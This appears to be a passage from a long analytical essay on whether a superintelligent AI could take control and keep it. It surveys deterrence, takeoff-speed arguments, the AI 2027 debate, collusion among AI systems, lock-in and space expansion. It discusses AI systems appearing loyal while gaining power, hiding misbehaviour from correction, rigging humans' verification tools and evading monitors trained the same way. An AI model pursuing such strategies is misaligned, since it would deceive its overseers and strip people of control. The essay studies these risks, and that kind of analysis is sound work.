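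*Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) describes a dilemma for states that race to build advanced AI. If nuclear deterrence survives, the winner won't rule the world, and if it fails, everyone is in danger. A state that expected to lose its deterrent next year would have a strong reason to use it or threaten to use it this year.

### Can missiles deter software?

Nuclear threats work only if the attacker has something to lose, such as a state's cities, and the defender knows where it is. A hostile AI might have copies running in a dozen countries, including the one it was attacking, and no government would bomb its own cities to destroy them. The government could instead cut the power to the country's data centres, if it knew which ones were running the copies and could manage without them.

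An AI that depended on human industry would still have good reason not to provoke a nuclear war, which would wreck the power grids and chip plants it needed. But no state would launch nuclear missiles over a theft, so the threat of nuclear war would hardly discourage the AI from stealing money or quietly gaining political influence.

An AI also wouldn't need to defeat an army that followed its advice. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect companies and armed forces to hand more and more decisions to AI, because those that refused would fall behind. Each step would save time or money, and people might lose effective control without a battle. This would be slower than an attack and would require the system to be useful and apparently loyal for years, but it would avoid most of the obstacles that Winter-Levy and Lalwani describe.

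### Sabotage as a deterrent

Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that rival states would act before a superintelligence appeared. A country that built one could dominate the others if it kept control of the system, and would put everybody in danger if it lost control. Its rivals have a reason to disable the project in either case, and if every government knows this, none can expect to finish building one. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

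A rival would start with spying and hidden sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks. If these failed, it would physically attack data centres or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading country couldn't easily protect itself. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to insiders and hackers.

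They think this standoff already exists but that states need to maintain it. They recommend that states agree on what each step of the ladder means and build data centres far from cities. States should also let inspectors check that a facility isn't training a dangerous new system, so that nobody attacks a data centre that only serves customers.

Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* recommends that people who think about AI read Cold War deterrence theory, but with discernment. Sabotaging an AI project differs from nuclear retaliation in several ways that weaken the comparison. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but no sensor can show that researchers have found a much better algorithm, so a rival might strike years too early, or wait for clear evidence and strike too late. Pimpale says sabotage only works before the lead is large, because afterwards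 the leader already has highly capable AI that has finished training.

The punishment is also much milder than the loss of cities that a country risks by starting a nuclear war, because a lost training run can be restarted from a saved copy. A government that expects only a delay may decide to try anyway. Secret sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault may succeed without deterring anyone, because the victim doesn't know it has been punished.

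Physical attacks would do more lasting harm, but a threat to attack a state with nuclear weapons is hard to believe. Hendrycks and colleagues mention two preventive attacks that people considered: Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union, and American plans in the early 1960s to cripple China's nuclear programme. Neither took place. States have bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which could respond with nuclear weapons.

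Sabotage could still delay a project and give more time to reach an agreement. It would be least useful against an AI that had already escaped, because its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) might be on computers that no government had identified.

### Killing everyone is harder than taking control

In 2025 RAND published a study of whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, the scientist who led it, summarises it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He worked with an engineer and a mathematician to try to disprove their own hypothesis, that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone and ignored whether it would want to.

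They examined three routes:

- Nuclear war probably wouldn't be enough. Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for the explosions, fallout and cold to kill everyone.
- An engineered pandemic is a plausible threat. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. The AI would therefore also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
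- Ordinary climate change wouldn't make the whole planet uninhabitable. Much stronger greenhouse gases could, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale without anyone stopping it.

The team found that an AI would need four capabilities to cause human extinction. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective, gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and keep running without people afterwards. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but cannot be ruled out.

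The study is useful because it counts survivors, which many discussions of catastrophe leave out. But it considers known dangers, mostly one at a time, so it can't put an upper limit on what a superintelligence might find. The first of the four capabilities also may not be necessary. An AI that already controlled the world's industry might make the Earth too hot for people by expanding that industry, even if it didn't intend to kill anyone.

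Extinction is also a poor measure of whether an AI could get its way, because most aims wouldn't require it.

| Outcome | What the AI must achieve | Does it need to manage without people? |
|---|---|---|
| Great damage | One or a few successful attacks | No, unless it wants to survive the damage |
| Control | Make people obey or leave them unable to resist, and keep it that way | No, people can go on working |
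| Extinction | Reach every surviving community | Yes, if it wants to keep running |

A system could do great damage and gain nothing. If it crippled the power grid, for example, it might shut itself down. Taking control requires more patience than causing damage, and it wouldn't have to precede human extinction or lead to it. But an AI in firm control could take decades over its next steps, so the isolated communities that make it hard for a pandemic to cause extinction would offer much less protection.

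### Who would run the power stations?

An AI that killed or drove away the people who maintain its hardware would soon struggle to keep running. Without operators and repair crews, much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and a data centre's backup generators usually have only a few days' fuel. Chips last longer. If one in ten failed each year, about a third would still work after ten years, but replacing the failed ones would require factories, pure chemicals and spare parts from all over the world.

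This dependence protects people from extinction much more than it protects them from being ruled. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, and have usually kept them working. An AI could pay or threaten its workers, and divide tasks so finely that few knew what they were helping to build. Workers could still strike or sabotage the machines, but to do so effectively they would have to coordinate, and the AI might be reading their messages.

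Automated industry would end the AI's dependence on people, but how soon would depend on how fast robots and factories could multiply. A patient AI wouldn't need to automate the whole economy first. It might need only robots that could maintain some solar panels and a stock of chips, plus the tools to build better factories before the chips wore out. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a scenario like this in which an AI takes over existing robots, cripples humanity and then rebuilds industry over far longer than a human lifetime.

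Nobody has a good answer to how small such a starting base could be. The supply chain for advanced chips suggests it would have to be large, but the AI could restart production with older kinds of chips, as long as it kept enough advanced ones to run itself in the meantime. Each new robot that can repair power lines or service chipmaking machines makes the required base smaller, no matter who built the robot or why.

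### Would people correct the failure in time?

An AI that tried to gain power might fail several times first, and people could learn from each attempt. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021, updated 2022), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimates how likely people are to learn too slowly. He divides the danger into six steps that would all have to happen by 2070, and gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones have happened.

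| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI agents that can plan and understand strategy at a high level | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build agents that won't seek power in unwanted ways than agents that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these agents seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage | 65% |
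| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5 percent. The fifth step concerns correction, and Carlsmith gave it 40 percent. He therefore thought that even after AI had done a trillion dollars of damage, people were more likely than not to stop the problem before it became permanent.

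He has several reasons for hope. Weaker systems would probably misbehave before stronger ones did, giving people a warning while they could still respond. Companies don't want products that disobey them, and governments can regulate or ban dangerous systems. Other AI systems would also help people. But competition might push some developers to keep using systems they knew to be dangerous, and a quick fix might only teach an AI to hide its misbehaviour.

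In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent, but he didn't give new figures for the steps. If only the fifth step had changed, its probability would have had to rise from 40 to at least 78 percent, so he had probably become more pessimistic about other steps too.

All these figures are one person's judgement, and the fifth is especially hard to test. Engineers have corrected many faulty machines, but none that were trying to avoid correction. The break-in at Hugging Face was the kind of warning Carlsmith hopes for. But a system that understood how people respond to warnings would have a reason to avoid giving one until it no longer expected to lose.

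## Would rival AI systems keep any one of them from taking control?

One of Carlsmith's reasons for hope was that other AI systems would help people against a hostile one. They could help only if they were nearly as capable as the hostile system, and a superintelligence that appeared suddenly might have no near equals. Whether it had near equals would depend on how far ahead its developers were and on the speed of takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far above that level. Takeoff is fast if it takes days or weeks and slow if it takes years.

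### Comparing the takeoff with the lead

Bostrom compares the length of a takeoff with the usual gap between competing projects. In Grace's summary of his historical cases, the leader was a few months to a few years ahead. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the United States launched its first satellite about four months after Sputnik.

Suppose two AI projects begin their takeoffs four months apart. If a takeoff lasts two weeks, the leader finishes more than three months before its rival starts. If it lasts ten years, the leader is only a thirtieth of the way through when the rival starts. Bostrom adds that an overlap doesn't guarantee a close race, because when progress accelerates during the takeoff, a project that started just behind can still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence.

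Pimpale expects a takeoff with present methods to last months to years, because each new model needs a long training run. Earlier writers imagined hand-written programs that could improve themselves within hours. Pimpale thinks a decisive advantage is less likely in a slow takeoff, since several projects would be taking off at the same time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, also expect slow takeoffs to preserve something closer to the existing balance of power, at least in the short term.

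Some of the disagreement is only about what "slow" means. According to *Superintelligence 6*, another post from the reading group, Bostrom uses "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries and "moderate" for those that last months or years. He thinks a moderate takeoff could produce either one dominant project or several.

### One basement or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated how many contenders there would be, in a series of blog posts in 2008 and in person in 2011. Hanson asked whether a small group would end up controlling all resources or the whole civilisation would take part. *Tracing the steps* contrasts his question with Yudkowsky's picture of "a brain in a box in a basement", a program that starts small, rewrites its own code and outcompetes the rest of the world. On Yudkowsky's view, each improvement makes the program better at finding the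 next one, so the first project to build such a program outpaces the others.

Hanson replied that in his nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable overall design do hugely better than another. He thought getting many details right mattered much more. If progress consists of thousands of small improvements, no single group is likely to find most of them, and a group that refuses to trade falls behind groups that trade. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* points out that Hanson still thought machine intelligence could make the world economy double within months, but he expected this growth to come from uploaded human brains working throughout the economy.

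Machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain uploading, and *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano took over as the main defender of gradual change. Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI built in a basement looks no more likely. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* argues that he greatly overrated clever algorithms compared with computing power. Training a leading model now takes data centres worth billions of dollars, so the contenders are a handful of large companies, more than Yudkowsky imagined and far fewer than Hanson did.

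These companies sell access to their models, as Hanson would have predicted. Grace suggests that a lone inventor of writing would have been unwise to hoard it to seize power, since writing is more useful when others can read. Unlike the inventor of writing, an AI company can run a million copies of its own model and have them work with each other, so at some point using the model privately might become worth more than selling access to it.

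### What a four-month lead is worth

If capability doubles every T months and the leader is L months ahead, the leader's advantage is a factor of

2^(L/T).

With a four-month lead and a doubling every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of two. If progress becomes ten times faster, a doubling takes about 12 days. A four-month lead then contains ten doublings, so the leader is ahead by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000.

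| Lead | Advantage if capability doubles every four months | Advantage if it doubles every 12 days |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.04 | 1.5 |
| One month | 1.2 | 5.7 |
| Four months | 2 | 1,000 |
| One year | 8 | 1 billion |

The calculation assumes that the lead stays the same length in calendar time while progress speeds up. Kokotajlo (2019) relied on a similar assumption in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*. He argued that a 30-year technological lead was probably enough for domination during the industrial era, so a lead of four months to three years would be enough once progress ran 10 to 100 times faster. Later, in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he called this an important mistake.

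He explains it with two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Projects behave the same way if each uses only its own discoveries. Once the leader's AI makes research ten times faster, the leader goes through ten doublings in the four months its rival needs to reach the same point.

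Kokotajlo compares the case where most new ideas are public to a strong wind that pushes both cars at once. If the whole tenfold gain is shared, the rival speeds up at the same moment as the leader and makes up the missing doubling in 12 days. The lead shrinks from four months to 12 days, but the leader's advantage is still a factor of two. Whether that advantage is a factor of two or 1,000 therefore depends on who benefits from faster research. Kokotajlo guesses that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research by itself at the start of a takeoff would probably still gain a decisive advantage, though he gives no calculation for that figure.

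Theft can close a gap even faster. A trained model is a set of files, and a rival with enough chips could run a stolen copy at once. But if capability doubles every 12 days, the leader's newest model would be nearly six times as capable as a copy stolen a month earlier, so the thief would have to keep stealing to keep up. A reader of Kokotajlo's review suggested that leaks and spying depend on people and won't speed up as much as the research. In that case, a leader could get much further ahead before its secrets leaked. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would outweigh the shared progress.

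Older AI abilities spread because they become cheap. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three quarters each year. At that rate, work that costs a billion dollars today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Many people would then have abilities that only the leaders used to have, which helps against older threats but may not help against the newest system.

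The other weak point is the word "capability". One common measure of AI progress is the length of task that a system can complete by itself, but a system that can handle tasks 1,000 times longer doesn't have 1,000 times as many factories or soldiers. If automated industry doubled its output once a year, as Binder estimates, a four-month head start in building it would give about 26 percent more output. But a small advantage can also matter more than its size suggests. If two systems try to break into the same computer, the slightly faster one may get in first and lock the other out.

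### Signs of a close race in 2026

Rival companies attempted some of the same feats in 2026. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude. They also report that prices have fallen faster than the amount of computing needed. By one 2026 estimate, the price of reaching a given score on tests of reasoning, mathematics and science has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023, partly because suppliers compete. For open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, better algorithms alone cut the computing needed for a given task about threefold a year.

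These figures don't measure how many months separate the leader from its rivals, or the best open-weight models from the best private ones. But suppliers can compete on price only if several of them offer similar abilities, so price competition fits a race with several contenders better than one project being far ahead. Companies could still compete over older abilities while one of them had a much better new system.

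We can infer much less from it about a future superintelligence. A company may keep its best model to itself, so outsiders can't always tell how far ahead it is. Followers can also catch up by training on the answers of a leader's model, but only while the leader sells access to it. A gap of a few months looks small because progress is still fairly slow. By the calculation above, it could become enormous if one company's research sped up tenfold and the company kept the results to itself.

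### Could the second-best AI protect people?

In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, a single AI called Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone in 2030. It infects the world with a dozen quietly spreading diseases, activates them with a chemical spray and hunts the survivors with drones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the leading AI acquires almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences stay about where they are, even though medicine in the story has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

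Buterin thinks defenders would benefit from the same technology. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the transmission of airborne diseases by a factor of 4. Sensors that told people within hours that they were infected might cut it by another factor of 3, and a general boost to the immune system by a further factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission 18-fold. A person with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so even measles would barely spread. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI could cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest could install lamps and filters by then.

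He makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. If everyone has AI that finds bugs, software developers can remove the bugs before release, so in the long run defenders have the advantage. People could also use their own AI to check what a more powerful system told them. These defences don't have to be perfect, because an AI that already held a strong position might not risk an attack that had a good chance of failing, even partly.

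Buterin says the plan works only if the attacker doesn't control the local authorities that provide security, can't disable all their defences at once, and doesn't persuade people that they need no defences. Yudkowsky doubts that people would prepare in time. Chatbots had by then encouraged delusions in some users, and he asked why nobody had built an AI that could talk those users out of them.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, accepts that careful preparation could defeat any particular attack, but fears that defenders six months behind would lose, perhaps to a strategy they hadn't thought of. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of one another, though he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than three months. Tom Davidson replies that a six-month lead matters little when building physical infrastructure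 takes years.

Each is probably right about a different kind of conflict. A system with a six-month lead couldn't build many factories in that time, so defenders would have time to install filters and sensors. But a better system can act within hours in hacking or persuasion, and at one doubling every 12 days, a six-month lead is a factor of more than 30,000.

The AI researcher Abram Demski raised a more basic problem. In the scenario, all the best AI systems are on the same side, and people would have to ask them for the defences, so the systems could supply ones that didn't quite work. Davidson suggested comparing an AI's list of the 50 most promising defensive projects with a list by human experts, since a good idea missing from the AI's list would be suspicious. Kokotajlo doubts that a company's staff would ever agree that such an omission proved the AI was hostile. Buterin's argument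 therefore works only if the second-strongest AI is truly loyal to people as well as close behind the strongest.

### Dividing the spoils

Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher, proposed in 2007 that AI systems should live under a constitution and police each other, because people would be too slow to police them. This could work if each system lost something when another broke the rules, but it would fail if they could all gain by breaking them together.

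In the discussion under Kokotajlo's post, Lukas Finnveden says he thinks that if there were several hostile superintelligences and no loyal one, they would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and then divide what they took. Another reader disagrees, arguing that if there were three such systems, one might do better by siding with humans against the other two in return for 80 percent of all future resources instead of a third.

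On those figures, and if the other two would certainly keep their word, the deal with humans is better only if it has at least a 42 percent chance of being fulfilled. For that to happen, the human side must win and then keep a promise to give away most of the future. Finnveden doubts that humanity would make such an offer credibly. Thane Ruthenis, another participant, thinks humans couldn't trust the AI either, because they couldn't enforce the deal or check that the AI meant to keep it. Ruthenis thinks the AI would rig any tool it gave them for checking, and would betray them once they stopped being useful.

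This argument is convincing for a deal with a superintelligence that no longer needs people. But while people still run the power stations and chip plants, they can bargain with their labor, which an AI would lose if it betrayed them. Their bargaining position weakens as robots take over these facilities.

To take control together, AI systems would also have to trust each other. The strongest of three partners could betray the other two after the victory, just as it could betray humans. In *AI 2027*, the American and Chinese systems solve this by jointly designing a successor, Consensus-1, that serves both their aims. Real systems would have to verify their successor's aims, and nobody can yet read a model's aims reliably from its weights. A superintelligence might be able to, but rivals would have strong reasons to hide something in the design.

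AI systems could also cooperate without an agreement. Demski notes that even thousands of AI companies would train their systems with similar methods on similar data. These systems might share a flaw and each independently decide to turn against people under the same conditions. A monitor that people built with the same training could miss the behaviour it was supposed to report.

### What a balance of power would leave for people

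If the systems didn't cooperate and none defeated the others, their rivalry could still harm people. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided a direct war, but the balance between them didn't protect smaller countries. In 1962 fourteen governments signed an agreement on the neutrality of Laos, and over the following decade American aircraft dropped more than two million tons of bombs on the country. Two superintelligences that could destroy each other's data centres might be just as careful with each other, but they would have no such reason to spare the power grid of a city that neither of them needed.

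Peaceful competition could also harm humans. If each system tried to build industry faster than its rivals, any system that used less energy to keep the Earth comfortable for humans would fall behind. Waste heat from all this industry could make the planet unlivable even if no system was strong enough to rule it.

Rivalry among AI systems is therefore a much better reason to doubt that one superintelligence would get everything it wanted than to doubt that humans would lose control.

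| Situation | Does one AI get everything it wants? | Do humans keep control? |
|---|---|---|
| One AI far ahead, with its own aims | Probably | No |
| One AI far ahead that obeys its owners | No, its owners decide | Only the owners |
| Several strong AIs, all with their own aims | No, they share or fight | Probably not |
| Several strong AIs, some of them loyal to people | Probably not | Possibly, if the loyal ones can defend them |

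Whether adding contenders is wise depends on how well a loyal system could defend people against a hostile one. Suppose there are five leading systems, each with an independent 20 percent chance of being hostile. The chance that at least one is hostile is 67 percent, compared with 20 percent for a single system, but the chance that all five are hostile is only about 1 in 3,000. Five systems are therefore much safer than one if defence is strong, but more dangerous if a single hostile system can do fatal damage before the others respond. Shared training methods would tend to make the systems loyal or hostile together, so the actual chance of at least one being hostile is lower than 67 percent, and the chance of all five being hostile is higher than 1 in 3,000.

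MacAskill and Moorhouse, in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, want many parties, within and across countries, to keep access to the most advanced AI so that nobody can use it to seize power. Buterin also wants to spread the technology, but opposes speeding up the most advanced AI to do it. Kokotajlo shares their worry about a single dominant AI and would prefer international regulation of AI development. He thinks people can tolerate some hostile systems only if the most powerful ones are on their side.

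## Once in control, how far and for how long could it rule?

Human rulers who defeated every opponent in their own countries rarely passed on their power intact. Francisco Franco ruled Spain for 36 years and chose Prince Juan Carlos to continue his regime. Less than two years after Franco died in 1975, Spain held free elections with the new king's support. Franco's control ended because he was mortal and his successor made different choices. A superintelligence that had defeated every opponent, or a few that had done so and agreed to share power, might avoid both problems. The result could be lock-in, in which some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, stays fixed for a very long time.

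### Why software could outlast a dynasty

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls his case for such stability "pretty hand-wavy". He could point only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel in support.

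In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that once AI can do everything a human mind can, an institution run by such AI could preserve a detailed set of goals and pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They do not claim that this is likely or good.

A human ruler's values die with him or pass imperfectly to his heirs, but a digital mind is a file that a computer can copy exactly. Stored files decay, so the system would keep several copies and compare them. Suppose each copy of a bit has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping in a year, and once a year a computer resets every bit to the value that most copies show. With nine copies, an error survives only if at least five copies of the same bit flip in the same year. For a mind of 100 terabytes, the chance of even one such error in a million years is about one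 in ten million. With eleven copies, the chance would be nearly as low over a trillion years. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover a virus that alters every copy at once.

Copies could also staff every institution. The last Russian tsar fell in 1917 after soldiers in Petrograd joined the crowds they had orders to suppress. An army and civil service of copies that shared the ruler's goals would have no reason to change sides, and the copies would not grow old.

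### What could still end its rule

Finnveden and his co-authors assume that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it, and that most of the world's economic and military powers have set up the institution and given it the means to defend itself. A superintelligence ruling for itself wouldn't have to satisfy its makers, but it would need goals definite enough to preserve, and it would first have to take control. Their paper describes what could happen after a takeover but gives no reason to expect one.

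Natural disasters look manageable. A supervolcano that ruined the world's harvests would do little harm to machines, which don't need food, and copies on other planets could replace any that a disaster destroyed. The Sun will make the Earth too hot for oceans in roughly a billion years, which leaves plenty of time to move. New stars will keep forming for at least a trillion years, according to *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021), a philosopher's study of how much of space a civilisation could ever observe or affect.

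Once the system ruled the Earth, only aliens or its own distant colonies could attack it from outside. Ord shows that aliens could be much closer than they looked. If they expanded at half the speed of light, they would be halfway here when the first light from their expansion arrived. At 99 percent of the speed of light, they would be 99 percent of the way here. Even at that speed, aliens who started a billion light years away would need about ten million more years to arrive.

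The system might also change its goals deliberately. It would usually have a reason not to, since a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones. A system that wanted above all to preserve a forest would expect the forest to be less safe if the system came to care only about chess. But some goals leave room for revision. For example, a system that aimed to follow the best moral arguments anyone could find would not make its current opinions permanent.

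Accidental change is harder to prevent, because storing a goal exactly doesn't settle how the system will apply it. The American constitution has banned "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, but judges now use them to forbid punishments that were routine then. A system whose goal is to protect people would have to decide whether an uploaded brain is a person. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the institution store the minds whose values it serves, so that it can wake a copy and ask. That would help, but a mind that woke after a million years would know about the present only what the current administrators told it, and they could get the answer they wanted by choosing what to tell it.

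### Would the copies stay loyal?

Copies stop being identical as soon as they learn different things. After ten years, a copy that has run a mine and a copy that has negotiated with people will have different skills and different views about what works.

Whether the copies also come into conflict depends on what they want. A thousand copies that all want the Earth covered in forest share an aim. But if each copy wants its own survival, they may fight over scarce chips, even though their goals are worded identically.

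The system could limit divergence by regularly restoring each copy from the original, but the copy would then lose what it had learned. To keep the knowledge without the drift in goals, the system would have to tell which changes in a copy affect what it knows and which affect what it wants. Robin Hanson describes a related problem in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a future economy of uploaded brains. He expects these minds to become less flexible as they adapt to particular work, much as old software becomes hard to modify, so that fresher copies eventually replace them.

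A superintelligence may not have a single original to restore from. Genewein and colleagues list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence. Such a collective might hold together only as long as its members gained from cooperating.

A system that improves itself also has to trust its successors. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one obstacle to this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They consider a system that acts only after proving that the action is safe. Before switching on a successor that uses the same rules of proof, it would want to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Löb's theorem implies that no consistent system of this kind can prove that about its own rules. It could approve a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

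A practical system could settle for strong evidence instead of proof, as engineers do, but small risks would then add up. If each new generation had a 1 percent chance of ending up with different aims, the original aims would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 generations. For a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 generations, the risk per generation would have to be about one in 9,500.

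But the number of generations may be limited. At technological maturity, few better designs would be left to build. A ruler without rivals could stop building new ones even earlier and keep a system whose aims it trusted, though a ruler with rivals would risk falling behind if it did so.

### Could one planner run an economy?

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could gather the knowledge an economy depends on. Much of it concerns particular times and places, such as which machine is idle or which shipper has half a load to fill, and it exists only in pieces, scattered among many people. Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere economise, though few of them know why the price rose.

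The arithmetic, which people in Hayek's time also doubted anyone could do, is no longer a serious obstacle. Solving the supply equations for ten million products by a basic method takes around 10²¹ steps, which one chip performing 10¹⁵ a second would finish in under two weeks. However, the solution would only be as accurate as the data in the equations, which would go out of date during the calculation.

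Sensors could supply many of the missing numbers. In an economy of robots, an idle machine can report that it is idle, and it has none of the career reasons a person might have to lie. Hayek's argument applies much better to people. They often can't put what they know into words, and they may not know what they would choose until they have to choose. They would also have good reason to understate how much they could produce if an unpopular ruler asked.

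The system could also use prices to allocate resources. Companies already plan internally while trading with one another, and copies of the system that shared an aim could bid against each other for steel or computing time. It would no longer decide who gets each tonne of steel, but it could still set the economy's goals and control the police.

Hayek's argument is therefore more about efficiency than power. The Soviet Union remained a superpower for decades despite planning its economy badly. Its waste helped bring it down once a richer rival had pulled ahead, but a superintelligence that ruled the whole world would have no such rival.

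### Orders that take years to arrive

No signal travels faster than light, and the resulting delay matters more to a mind that thinks faster. The last column of the table shows how long the delay would seem to a system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a person.

| Destination | Light's travel time, one way | Equivalent for a mind 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| Other side of the Earth | 0.07 seconds | About a minute |
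| Moon | 1.3 seconds | 21 minutes |
| Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 50 hours to 15 days |
| Nearest star | 4.2 years | 4,200 years |
| Centre of our galaxy | 26,000 years | 26 million years |
| Andromeda galaxy | 2.5 million years | 2.5 billion years |

Even on Earth, such a system couldn't work as one tightly connected mind, because each half would wait two minutes for the other's reply. It would work more like an organisation whose offices write to each other. That is enough to rule a planet, since factories and armies move far more slowly than messages.

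Mars would need a local governor with authority to act alone. In the Spanish empire, where letters from Madrid took months, officials answered orders that didn't suit local conditions with the formula "I obey but do not comply." Punishing a governor on Mars who said this would also be slow. In the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*, Sandberg observes that a missile fired at Mars takes months to arrive, so the people there have time to move out of the way. Spreading out would protect rebel colonies from a superintelligence as much as it would protect the superintelligence from its enemies.

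A ruler couldn't command other star systems in any ordinary sense. It could only send out copies of itself and rely on them to want the same things thousands of years later. A speaker in an 80,000 Hours interview makes a similar point about humans, who all still live on or near Earth. Once they have spread too far apart to coordinate, the speaker argues, it will be too late to agree on anything that should hold for all their descendants.

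### Reaching other galaxies

A superintelligence could launch probes carrying copies of itself toward every galaxy within reach using only the energy the Sun emits in six hours, if Armstrong and Sandberg are right that a self-copying machine could weigh 30 grams. They expect the machine's AI and blueprints to take up little more than a few grams. At the storage density of DNA, one gram could hold about a million copies of a 100-terabyte mind, leaving ample room for error correction.

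Stopping is the hard part. Launchers at home can supply the initial speed, but the probe has to carry the fuel for braking. A rocket with exhaust speed u can shed a speed of

v = c × tanh[(u/c) × ln(m₀/m₁)],

where m₀ is its mass with fuel, m₁ is its mass without, and c is the speed of light. The fuel needed rises extremely steeply with speed. A fusion rocket with an exhaust speed of 8.4 percent of light speed must start braking at about 450,000 times its final mass to stop from 80 percent of light speed. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore match each type of engine to a speed it can manage. The last column compares the energy of motion with humanity's present energy use.

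| Engine for braking | Speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Energy of motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 9 months of human energy use |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 17 months |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kilograms | 1.6 days |

The paper cautiously leaves out braking methods that need less fuel, such as a magnetic sail that pushes against the target galaxy's magnetic field. But it acknowledges that the fission design is less cautious, because it assumes that 90 percent of the available energy is usable, and a small shortfall would enormously increase the fuel needed. The probes would also have to keep working after millions of years in space, and collisions with dust would destroy some of them, so the sender would have to launch spares.

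The expansion of the universe limits how far a superintelligence could reach. Ord calculates that light leaving the Earth today can eventually reach anything that is now within 16.5 billion light years, a region with about 20 billion galaxies. Fewer than 5 percent of the galaxies astronomers can observe lie inside it, because the space between us and the rest is growing too fast. A slower probe's range shrinks in proportion to its speed, provided it stops now and then to speed up again, since expansion gradually slows anything that coasts. At half the speed of light, a probe could reach an eighth of the volume, and at a tenth, a thousandth.

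A ruler could hear back from far fewer galaxies than it could reach. Ord puts the limit for a round trip at 8.2 billion light years, half the maximum one-way distance, and around two billion galaxies lie within that range. Copies sent further could keep pursuing the original aims, but nobody at home could ever learn whether they did.

In about 150 billion years, the expansion of the universe will have cut off our group of 55 or so galaxies from all the others. Ord expects that until then, ideological conflict and war could spread between settlements, and they would have to keep their goals in harmony. Afterwards, disasters could no longer spread between them, but they also couldn't correct one another. He adds that a civilisation whose values had drifted far enough might count as replaced rather than as surviving.

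These figures assume that dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion, keeps a constant density. Cosmologists haven't settled whether it does. If dark energy weakened enough for the acceleration to stop, the number of reachable galaxies would have no fixed limit. If it grew stronger, expansion could eventually tear apart galaxies and even atoms.

### How the answer depends on the aim

Sandberg told 80,000 Hours that it is hard to predict what a civilisation will achieve, especially because nobody knows what goals future people will have. The same is true of a superintelligence, and its chances of success depend heavily on what it wants.

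| Kind of aim | Example | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Modest and local | Keep one data centre running for 50 years | Money and people's tolerance |
| Needs control of the Earth | Stop anyone from ever building a rival AI | Victory over states and other AIs, then lock-in |
| Grows with resources | Do as much computation as possible | Industry in space, then probes |
| Depends on others' free choices | Win a fair election | Agreement that nobody has forced or faked |
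| Forbidden by physics or logic | Send a message into the past | Nothing would be enough |

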